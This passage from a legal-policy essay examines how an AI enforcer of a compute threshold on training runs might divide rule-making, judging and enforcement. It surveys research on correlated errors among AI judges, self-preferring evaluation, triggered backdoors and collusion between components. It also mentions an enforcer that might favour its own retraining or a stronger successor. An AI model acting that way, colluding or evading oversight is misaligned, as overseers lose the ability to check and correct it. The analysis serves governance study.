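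The enforcer has to estimate the number of operations in a run because no meter shows it. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total and reach 10²⁶ in about 145 days. At 35 per cent, the total by then is 8.8 × 10²⁵ and the run is lawful, while at 45 per cent it is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The enforcer must therefore decide how sure it has to be before it acts, which in a courtroom would be a question about the burden of proof. In close cases, the assumptions behind the estimate would decide the outcome, even though the component that produces it looks like a measuring instrument.

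The enforcer also has to act before the run grows too large, so it must forecast the run's size as well as measure it. Developers plan their runs, which makes forecasting easier. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the AI Act's recitals, developers are expected to know before training ends that they will pass the threshold.

The hardest of the six acts is deciding what counts as one run. Suppose four runs use 3 × 10²⁵ operations each, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ in all. They are clearly one run if a developer saves a single model after each and then resumes training it, and clearly four if unrelated companies carry out one each. The answer is less clear if a developer trains four models on different subjects and merges them, or trains three models to write study material for a fourth. Existing laws help with some of these cases. SB 53 adds the computing that a developer uses for later modifications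 to the total for the original model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a smaller variant of a large model still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one did. The enforcer's mandate mentions only a "training run", so the enforcer has to decide the remaining cases itself.

If the enforcer decides that the four runs count as one, it applies the mandate to one company's conduct, which looks like judging. But every other developer with a similar plan will change it, as American employers had to after the Labor Board announced its 1966 rule about lists of employees. Under the procedural test, the decision is an order if the enforcer opens a case against the developer and a rule if it publishes a draft definition for comment.

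A halt also names one developer and applies an existing limit, so Marshall would have called it the work of a court. Holmes's test suggests it is not, because the halt governs future conduct and the developer has not yet broken the rule. Cutting the power is the physical act at the bottom of Kelsen's hierarchy, like a bailiff taking money, provided that someone has already decided the case. If the enforcer cuts the power as soon as its forecast crosses the threshold, it decides the case by that same act. Revising the threshold sets a general standard for the future, so it is legislative by every test of content that separates legislating from judging.

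| Act | By content | By procedure | By performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering data centres | Unclassified | No proceeding to go by | Executive, or judicial if a court demands the data |
| Estimating a run's size | Fact-finding, with a choice about doubt | Depends on the proceeding it serves | Executive, or judicial as a finding at trial |
| Treating four runs as one | Decides a case and makes law | Order or rule | Executive, or legislative as a definition in a statute |
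| Ordering a halt | Applies a rule, but looks to the future | Order | Executive, or judicial as an injunction |
| Cutting power | Carries out a decision, if there was one | No separate proceeding | Executive |
| Revising the threshold | Makes a rule | Rule, or a mere calculation if a statute gives the formula | Executive, or legislative if a legislature does it |

The performer test is the least useful of the three here. If the governments treat the enforcer as an executive agency, all six acts are executive, and if they place it outside every branch, the test cannot classify any of them. The procedural test is only slightly more useful, because a machine has no separate proceedings for making rules and deciding cases unless someone builds them.

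Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, class some much simpler machines as adjudicating and others as making rules. They imagine a federal agency whose software forecasts which stretches of pipeline are about to fail and automatically orders the operator's system to shut them, which they class as adjudication. They class each red light set by Los Angeles's machine-learning traffic system as a rule, because it applies to anyone who wants to drive along the street at that moment. Both machines turn computer output into a command to stop. The labels differ only because of how many people the command covers, and a red light at three in the morning may cover only one driver.

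### What happens to a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If their efficiency triples every year, a run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations will produce as good a model after one year as 10²⁶ operations do now, and after two years a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ will be enough. An enforcer still using the 10²⁶ threshold at that point would allow runs almost nine times as powerful, in effect, as any the governments meant to allow.

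Tripling is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.8 a year, with a margin of error from five months to fourteen. After two years, matching the performance of a 10²⁶ run could therefore take as little as 3.6 × 10²⁴ or as much as 3.0 × 10²⁵. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attributed most of the gains to a change in model design that helps large models far more than small ones, so the rate depends on which models one compares.

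An enforcer that updates the threshold has to choose the models, the measure of performance and the margin for error, and each choice affects who may train what, so it is setting rules even if the work is called recalculation in its mandate. Coglianese and Lehr noticed that whether rerunning the same algorithm produces a new rule depends on how the original rule was worded. If an agency's rule states a particular limit, running the algorithm again on new data produces a new rule, which would normally need a fresh round of public comment. But if the original rule says that an algorithm will keep setting the limit, no new proceeding is probably necessary, though they thought courts might object to the lack of reasons and transparency.

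### The EU's threshold and California's

Under the AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. A provider can contest this by showing what its model can and cannot do, and the Commission can also designate models that fall below the line. The threshold therefore creates only a rebuttable presumption about a model's abilities, whereas under the enforcer's mandate it is conclusive.

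The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, which the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. A summary by the legal publisher LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), notes that such acts may change only "non-essential" elements of a law. That term is as elastic as Marshall's "details", since it covers a threshold that determines which companies have the heaviest duties.

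The Commission also enforces the rules it can amend. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. So far it has been slow to move the threshold, though someone who fears concentrated power might expect it to be too eager. In October 2025 its research arm published studies that covered the threshold, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), and by February a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and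 tens of models would soon pass the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July still set it at 10²⁵.

The European case also shows that a revision can go in either direction. Better efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep models below a fixed level of ability. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models grow, a threshold meant to identify them should probably rise, or it will cover dozens of ordinary ones too. An enforcer told only to keep its threshold up to date could defend either a cut to 10²⁵ or an increase to 10²⁷, and it would be making policy in both cases.

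California does not give this choice to the enforcer. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. The attorney general brings cases, and a court decides them. The drawback is delay, because if a recommendation takes a year to become law and efficiency triples in that time, the new threshold will be three times too high when it takes effect.

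A legislature could avoid some of the delay, without delegating anything, by enacting a schedule in advance, for example 10²⁶ this year, 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The schedule would depend on an accurate forecast of efficiency gains. If efficiency only doubled each year, the right figure after two years would be 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the enforcer would stop runs less than half as large as the legislature intended. A range might work better, whether the enforcer is a human agency or an artificial one. The legislature would set the aim and the outer limits, and the enforcer's proposals would take effect only after another body approved them.

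### Whether automation merges the functions

Several legal scholars think automation makes this kind of division much harder. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict a new form of law that they call the *microdirective*. Lawmakers would enact a general goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands for every possible situation. When someone faced a legal choice, a machine would send them the command that applied. A developer might receive the message "You may run these 20,000 chips until noon on 3 May." Casey and Niblett think the law could adapt to new situations "without further legislative or judicial action".

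It is hard to say which function that message performs. It is as specific as a judgment, yet it sets a standard for future conduct, and the machine that sends it may also be able to switch off the chips. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that putting law into code folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". She reasons that a program needs precise conditions, so someone has to remove the ambiguity from the legal text, which is an act of interpretation. If the program also carries out its own results, whoever wrote it has decided the cases before they arise. In the training-run example, the programmer who writes the line that adds runs together has already decided the case of every developer who later splits a run.

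Hildebrandt is right about programs of that kind, but her argument applies less to an enforcer that can read ordinary language and weigh an unfamiliar case, because nobody would need to remove the ambiguity beforehand. The functions could still merge, but they would do so because one system performs all of them.

Casey and Niblett's description also has two stages, compiling the catalogue and selecting from it. If the machine publishes the catalogue before any case arises, a different machine can do the selecting and a court can examine both. If it composes each command on demand, there is no catalogue to publish. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would check an AI agent's acts as they happen against the legislation and court decisions then in force. Legislators and judges could change these rules without modifying the agent, though the system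 would still have to interpret them.

An enforcer can act quickly without merging its functions. Steps that take a millisecond each can remain distinct if each one leaves a record that the next cannot alter. Fast automation does remove the time in which a person could object, but this problem is easier to solve for training runs than for most cases because they take so long. The developer with 20,000 chips needs two more weeks to get from 9 × 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶, which is long enough for a short hearing. With ten times as many chips it would need only a day and a half, so the enforcer would have to give its warning earlier. The speed of the technology therefore doesn't justify leaving out the hearing.

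Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, worries about AI systems that both make the law and enforce it. Rules that adapt in real time would lack the generality and publicity people expect of law, and he thinks they would amount to arbitrary power. He also fears that perfect enforcement could punish people before they could challenge a rule in court. Ordinarily, a developer who objects to having its four runs counted as one might go ahead and argue the point afterwards. If the enforcer can always cut the power first, the developer needs some way to get a ruling without starting a run.

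Kolt adds that a system with influence over the rules that apply to it has an opportunity to write its own law. As an early sign, he points to the document that guides the behaviour of Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Its listed authors include five employees and several Claude models, which the company invited to contribute. The problem would be sharper for the enforcer. It may need retraining to keep up with developers, and that might take more than 10²⁶ operations. It would then be deciding whether its own training run was lawful, or revising the threshold that its successor had to meet. Locke's objection to lawmakers who exempt themselves would apply directly. Even a conscientious enforcer might judge that the world was safer with a stronger enforcer, and nobody else would have checked that judgment.

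### Delegating to an algorithm

Coglianese and Lehr are more relaxed about giving power to machines. They conclude that the nondelegation doctrine would rarely stop Congress from letting an agency make rules by algorithm. A learning algorithm needs an *objective function*, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. They reason that courts that accept "the public interest" as an intelligible principle should also accept a goal precise enough for a computer. They also argue that an algorithm lacks the self-interest that makes courts suspicious of delegating to private companies, and that officials can always reject its output or "pull the plug".

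Their last argument is that algorithms are measuring tools, and a food inspector who uses a thermometer doesn't delegate power to it. A court saw no improper delegation when the communications regulator relied on a private company's measurements of local radio markets, because the regulator still decided whether a combination of stations served the public.

The comparison suits the enforcer's meters well and its estimates less well. It fails for the four runs, since no instrument can measure whether they *ought* to count as one. The argument about objective functions has a different weakness. A precise goal guides the machine, but somebody has to choose that goal, and if agency staff choose it, the legislature may not have set the limit that *Whitman* requires it to set. An enforcer with the objective "minimise the danger from AI training" could pursue that goal in great detail, with almost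 no limit on what it could forbid. The mandate to stop runs above 10²⁶ operations leaves the enforcer much less discretion, but only while the number stays fixed.

Coglianese and Lehr were writing about the machine learning of 2017. They assumed that algorithms do not set their own objectives and that people keep ultimate control, though they admitted that in fast-moving settings officials might be able to correct a system only afterwards. Their case depends mostly on those assumptions, which are most doubtful for a superintelligent enforcer. If the governments cannot overrule the enforcer, they have handed over a power that they may not be able to take back, and whether anyone can still revoke the grant will matter more than how it is worded.

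### Defining functions by inputs and outputs

A designer has one freedom that judges lack. Judges inherit words like "legislative" and have to fit acts to them, while a designer can simply stipulate what each component receives and what it may send out. The enforcer might have four:

- a meter, which receives readings from data centres and returns an estimate with a margin of error;
- a judge, which receives the estimate, the developer's reply and the current rules, and returns a verdict with reasons;
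- a switch, which receives a signed verdict and cuts power to the chips it names;
- a rule-setter, which receives statistics on efficiency without any developer's name, and returns a threshold that takes effect in six months.

This would achieve some things that constitutions cannot. Human legislators know who will gain from a bill, but the rule-setter would not be told. The designer may be no better than a judge at measuring discretion, but can also limit it numerically, as Congress did when it let the President change the duty on barium dioxide by no more than half. The switch could only carry out a verdict, and the rule-setter might be free to choose any number between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

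The four runs are a hard case for this scheme. If the meter reports a single run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, it has decided the case. If it reports four runs, the judge has to decide whether to add them up, and will need to know who owned the chips and whether the models shared any parts. The designer could add a box labelled "linked runs" to the meter's report, but somebody has to define "linked", and the meter has to decide when to tick the box. Hildebrandt describes the same shift in systems that lawyers build by labelling legal texts. The power to interpret passes to the people who choose the labels, and the people who apply the labels may change the meaning again by accident.

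A component can also exceed its role while keeping to its format. The meter's assumption about chip speed can decide a close case even when the meter returns the kind of number it should. A very capable rule-setter might identify each developer from the statistics and set a threshold just below one company's next run.

Legal experience supports one of these two worries more than the other. Investigators of chemical attacks nearly decided the question of guilt by establishing who dropped the canister, and they would have done so whatever their motives. An AI meter's report on an ambiguous run will likewise partly settle what the judge is supposed to decide. The worry that a rule-setter would target a particular company rests on how people with power behave, and an AI might or might not behave the same way. Components built from the same model could also work together to get around their formats,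 but that possibility concerns their independence rather than how their jobs are defined.

### Writing the rules further ahead

Someone might answer that the four runs are a problem only because the governments failed to think of them. Human lawmakers leave gaps partly because they cannot foresee every case. A superintelligence could perhaps list thousands of ways to split a training run before the mandate took effect and propose an answer for each. The judge would then have little to interpret, and the line between making rules and applying them would be much clearer. Guenther's *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* traces this hope of settling exactly what each person must do in each situation through a long history of attempts to perfect the law, and considers what a constitutional democracy might lose by pursuing it.

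Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, expects most attempts to rewrite law as code to fail, as earlier attempts to replace every flexible standard with a rule did. Those failures are weaker evidence about a superintelligence than about a committee of lawyers. Hildebrandt's objection is harder to dismiss because it applies however clever the drafter is. People change their behaviour in response to a published rule, which alters the future that the drafter tried to predict. If the enforcer announced that runs are linked when the models share parts, developers would look for another way to pass on what one model had learned. The enforcer could anticipate many of these tricks, but the developers might have very capable AI systems of their own.

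Writing a complete rule takes no foresight. "All computing under common ownership within a year counts as one run" covers every case, but it would also halt hundreds of small, unconnected projects at a large university if they happened to add up to 10²⁶. Foresight is needed to write a complete rule that also gives acceptable results, but it isn't enough. The governments could foresee what would follow from treating a group of hospitals' four medical models as a single run, and they would still have to decide whether the benefit to patients justified the risk.

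In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that better computing favours flexible standards and case-by-case law over detailed rules. People usually object to a standard such as "reasonable" because nobody knows how a court will apply it. If software can predict that, the objection is weaker and there is less reason to write detailed rules in advance. Casey and Niblett start from similar technology but expect a catalogue of commands, so better prediction does not by itself favour either form of law.

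A complete catalogue would also shift power to the enforcer. If the enforcer writes an answer for every case, it has in effect judged them all in advance, and a separate judge can only check the facts. The governments could insist on approving the catalogue, but nobody can read a million entries carefully, so approval would become a formality. The enforcer might do more good by using its foresight to write questions instead of answers. It could ask a human legislature about fifty of the most disputed ways of splitting a run, without naming any developer, and the legislature could answer in public before anyone had started such a run. A separate judge would apply those answers to similar cases, and the enforcer would send new questions each year as developers invented new methods.

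## Checking whether separate AI components are independent

A human legislature is plainly separate from an AI judge, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI judge is separate from the AI enforcer whose cases it hears. Even if the two run on different computers and exchange only signed messages, they may be copies of one model that a single developer can retrain.

Madison (1788) argued in *The Federalist 51* that to keep the departments of government separate, each should have "a will of its own". He inferred that its members should depend as little as possible on the other departments for their appointment or pay. He made an exception for appointing judges, because the work needs special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever chose them. But he relied most on officials' motives, and wanted them to have both the legal means and a personal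 reason to resist when another department oversteps.

Some of Madison's conditions for independence carry over to AI components. Choosing and training a model is like appointing an official, supplying it with computing power is like paying the official's salary, and retraining it is like dismissing the official. An outsider could find out who controls each of these. An official's personal reason to resist the other branches has no obvious counterpart in an AI component. Madison also did not discuss another kind of dependence, in which two components may make the same mistakes even though neither relies on the other.

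### The access-control model

Computer security engineers already divide an enforcer's tasks between components. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes four in its 2014 guide to attribute-based access control, a method of deciding who may open which file. Administrators use one component to write and store the policy. Another supplies facts about the user and the file. A third compares the request with the policy and decides whether to allow it, and the fourth, placed between the user and the file, carries out the decision. The four correspond closely to rule-setting, monitoring, adjudicating and enforcing.

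Suppose a hospital lets nurses open the records of patients on their own ward while they are on shift. When a nurse asks for a file, the information component looks up her ward and the rota, the decision component approves the request because the patient is on her ward and she is on shift, and the enforcement component opens the file. An auditor can test the decision component with invented requests, because each has one right answer. If the enforcement component opens a file after a refusal, the auditor will find out by comparing its log with the decision component's. Since the decision component has no discretion, it hardly matters who built it, as long as somebody tests it.

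Suppose the hospital lets nurses open any record for which they have "a good clinical reason". A simple program cannot apply that phrase. The administrators could replace it with a list of approved reasons, but then they would have decided most cases in advance. They could instead have a senior doctor tick a box marked "good reason", but then the doctor would really be deciding, even though the tick is classed as information in the design. Either way, the four components remain as separate as before, but the discretion has moved into the policy or the input data. The hospital could keep the discretion in the decision component by using an AI that can weigh reasons, but the auditor would no longer have an agreed set of right answers to test it against.

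### Three designs from 2026

Several recent papers apply constitutional language to AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a government for agents with different owners that work together online. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a larger framework of the same kind. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) sets out a model called AAM/5C for the computer systems of large companies.

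| Design | Who makes the rules | Who carries them out | Who judges | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCity | Agents, within a constitution that people write | Software, and the agents that win the work | A panel of people | Pilots with five agents |
| AgentCity's companion framework | Agents and agent institutions | Agents running in protected hardware | Independent checks, then a "Judicial DAO" with human oversight | None, only a worked example |
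| AAM/5C | People | Whichever system holds the resource | A rule-based policy engine | None |

In AgentCity, agents legislate by voting on *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that run automatically. A proposal needs at least five sponsors, and 60 per cent of the agents must take part in the vote. Software then checks the result against the constitution, for instance whether it exceeds the budget. Agents bid for the tasks that the contract creates, and a monitoring module freezes any agent that behaves unusually. A panel of at least five people can lift the freeze, order sanctions or amend the constitution. The agent's human owner bears any penalties, and Ruan and Zhang expect the whole group to behave well if most owners make sure their own agents do.

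The branches overlap more than the scheme suggests. The agents that vote on the contracts also bid for the work, similar to how one class of nobles filled all of Venice's tribunals. Four "clerk" agents cannot vote, but one briefs the voters before a debate and another turns the outcome into code. Software compares the code with the approved proposal, which limits the second clerk. Checking which facts the first clerk leaves out is harder. Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are trustworthy and leave analyzing dishonest ones to later work.

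Ruan and Zhang have planned an experiment with 200 agents over 200 rounds, with ten runs at each of four levels of governance, from none to the full system. Halfway through, they would remove 20 reputable agents and add 15 hostile ones, including a bloc of five that vote identically. They predict that the system will catch at least 80 per cent of such blocs within two legislative rounds, and that agents will complete more than 80 per cent of the project's milestones under the full system and less than 40 per cent with no governance. These are 3 of 23 hypotheses for this experiment, and the paper has no results for any of them. The five-agent pilots, which used mock contracts, showed only that the set-up was workable. A second planned experiment would vary the number of agents from 50 to 1,000.

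Even good results would leave it largely uncertain whether the components are independent. Identical votes are the easiest kind of collusion to detect, and a program with fixed rules stands in for the human judges. Ruan and Zhang also concede that their checks are weaker if the agents verifying each other's work all run on the same model, and that the design needs at least one honest branch.

The companion framework has more institutions and less evidence to support them. Ruan plans more than sixty, but only about eight appear in the worked example, a financial settlement between countries. The "Judicial DAO" would be a decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that makes decisions through a blockchain. The paper cites other people's research, in which attacks on agents succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time in one security benchmark and 31.4 per cent of the agents in a simulated economy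 became deceptive. These figures are a good reason to want some safeguard, but they don't show whether three branches would have done better than one.

AAM/5C is the closest of the three to the NIST model. A language model proposes an action, and a policy engine checks it against policies that people have signed. Another component then issues a short-lived permit, which an enforcement point verifies before the action takes place. In Goujon's example, the language model proposes rerouting network traffic to increase sales, and the engine rejects this because the policy forbids routing changes during a software deployment. Two people must sign any policy that permits more, but one person can restrict a policy immediately. This avoids the problem Gorsuch saw in delegating power to a president, which is that the power is easy to grant and hard to take back.

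Goujon acknowledges several weak points. The engine always gives the same verdict on the same input, so an agent that falsifies the input gets a "deterministic and false verdict". The facts that matter must therefore come from a component other than the agent under review. But the component that issues the permits also certifies some of those facts, so an attacker who controlled it could distort the decisions it is supposed to carry out. An attacker who controlled the policy engine would not need to control any other component.

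The book sets targets but reports no results. Goujon wants the system to refuse more than 99 per cent of undesirable acts and wrongly refuse fewer than 0.5 per cent of legitimate ones. The cost estimates are also assumptions, but they are a useful reminder that separation takes staff. In the central scenario, the people who write and audit the policies account for 60 per cent of the annual running cost.

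### Shared mistakes

It is easier to study whether different AI systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. In one dataset, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if wrong answers were random. In a larger dataset of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

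Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the agreement between rankings may be justified, since some applicants suit no firm. But it still undermines one of the benefits Waldron saw in dispersed power, that a person whom one office has failed can turn to another.

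Similarity also affects how AI systems judge each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the effect remained, though weaker, after allowing for each model's accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model did better on a version of the test with known answers. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which weakens the case for relying on one superintelligent component to catch another's errors.

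Statisticians can express the loss of independence as an effective number of judges. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent ones. The correlation is 0 when the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.391. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18, so the panel was worth about two independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

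The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 per cent. What counts as an error is somewhat uncertain, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and people often disagree about such sentences. Human judges do not err independently either, and Kohli puts human panels at between 4.0 and 5.8 effective judges.

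Later studies reached similar conclusions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6. Errors correlated more within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving new instructions to a model from an existing one. The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed every individual judge, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

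These panels voted, whereas the branches of a government more often act in sequence, and each can stop the others. Suppose a monitoring component wrongly reports a breach in 10 per cent of cases, a judging component is equally prone to error, and a penalty requires both to find a breach. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both will be wrong in 4.6 per cent, because the correlation adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.6 percentage points. The second component still prevents more than half of the wrongful penalties, but it lets through nearly five times as many as a designer who assumed independence would expect.

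Kohli's figures also show the drawback of giving every judge a veto. The majority was wrong on about 280 of 1,000 items. All nine judges agreed on only 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Requiring unanimity would therefore have cut the mistakes by about nine-tenths but left 681 items undecided. That may suit a court that sends people to prison, but it suits an enforcer less well if failing to act in time could be a disaster.

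A designer could run the same test on an enforcer's components before relying on them, using cases with known answers and recording which components fail on which cases. Low correlation between their failures would be good evidence that they do not share ordinary blind spots, but it would not rule out a shared instruction. Ruan and Zhang describe a model provider that secretly trains a model to give biased answers in response to a trigger. Components built on that model could all pass the test and later fail together. Ruan and Zhang's experiment does not test for this directly.

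### Whether machines need the remedy

Someone might object that all this checking is meant to correct specifically human flaws. Madison wrote in the same essay that if men were angels, no government would be necessary, and that government by angels would need no controls. Smith (2015), in *Tools, Oracles, Genies and Sovereigns*, describes the American constitution as a mechanism to compensate for the shortcomings of human nature. He thinks AI could perform the tasks of government with very low *agency costs*, the losses that arise when people serve themselves instead of those they act for. Yudkowsky had relied on a similar idea when he designed the Sysop.

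The objection has some force, because a well-designed AI judge would not take bribes and need not feel attached to a decision it had made earlier in the case, as Kennedy feared Castille might. If separation existed only to restrain greed and pride, a machine without them could safely perform several tasks. But an honest component can still misread a meter, and a company that loses its case still needs someone to re-examine the evidence. The objection also assumes that people know the AI is well designed, and one way they might find out is by having a second component examine the first one's work.

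An AI without human failings would also lack the self-interest that Madison counted on to make officials defend their offices. An AI judge that cared nothing for its office might give up its jurisdiction as soon as another component asked for it. The designer would have to train it to resist, and might overdo it. A judge rewarded for finding fault with the monitor, for example, would have a reason to invent faults.

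Smith concedes that the humans who cause agency costs may design the machines and use them for their own benefit, though he thinks this unlikely. He is much less hopeful about an AI "sovereign", which he doubts anyone could control. He is optimistic mainly about systems that people can direct, so his optimism depends heavily on who those people are.

### One ruler behind every component

*The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture by the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025), describes how one person might direct them all. Rozenshtein argues that American presidents have never fully controlled the executive branch, mainly because nobody can supervise nearly three million employees. Officials delay, misunderstand or quietly resist, and often do not know what the president wants. President Truman predicted that Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders and nothing would happen.

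AI could remove that obstacle. A government could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it in every agency to check memos and recommendations against his likely preferences. Agencies could then apply his likely views to matters he has never considered, such as wetland permits and organic labels. Rozenshtein thinks this would not require superintelligence. *Slaughter*, decided the following year, gave presidents more legal authority over the agencies, and a system like this would give them a practical way to use it.

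Rozenshtein admits that some people would call this democratic, since the president is elected and the officials are not. He answers that delay, professional independence and expert dissent may help protect a country from tyranny. But this friction also protects officials who are lazy or wrong, and it can frustrate a policy that people voted for, so the case for keeping all of it is weak. The lecture is also a forecast. Its nearest real example is a government team that used a language model to sort employees' replies to an email, which is far from steering every decision.

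The remedies he suggests would face familiar obstacles. Congress could require agencies to get its approval before deploying powerful systems, but the president could veto the bill. An independent inspector general could examine the systems, but might come under the agencies' influence. Engineers could try to design the AI to obey the law, but they would first have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means.

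A developer that can retrain every component of an enforcer has the same kind of control as a minister who can dismiss the board, the inspector and the tribunal. Retraining may be harder to notice, because a dismissal is usually public and leaves a vacancy, and the dismissed official can complain to a newspaper. A retrained AI judge keeps its name and role, and may give the same verdicts as before except in the few cases that matter to the developer. A shared developer could therefore link two components, as a shared party links two branches in Levinson and Pildes's account, however well the designer had separated the components' formats.

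One way to give the components something like separate wills is to put them under rival governments. Each government could choose a different developer and hold the keys to one component, so that no government could change both the judge and the switch. Each would then have its own reason to expose a change that favoured another, which is close to what Madison wanted. The likely drawback is deadlock, as when Russia and China blocked action on Iran. Rival control would also not guarantee different mistakes, because accurate models from different companies tend to make similar ones. The governments would still have to measure shared errors, on cases the developers had never seen, and repeat the measurement whenever anyone retrained a component.
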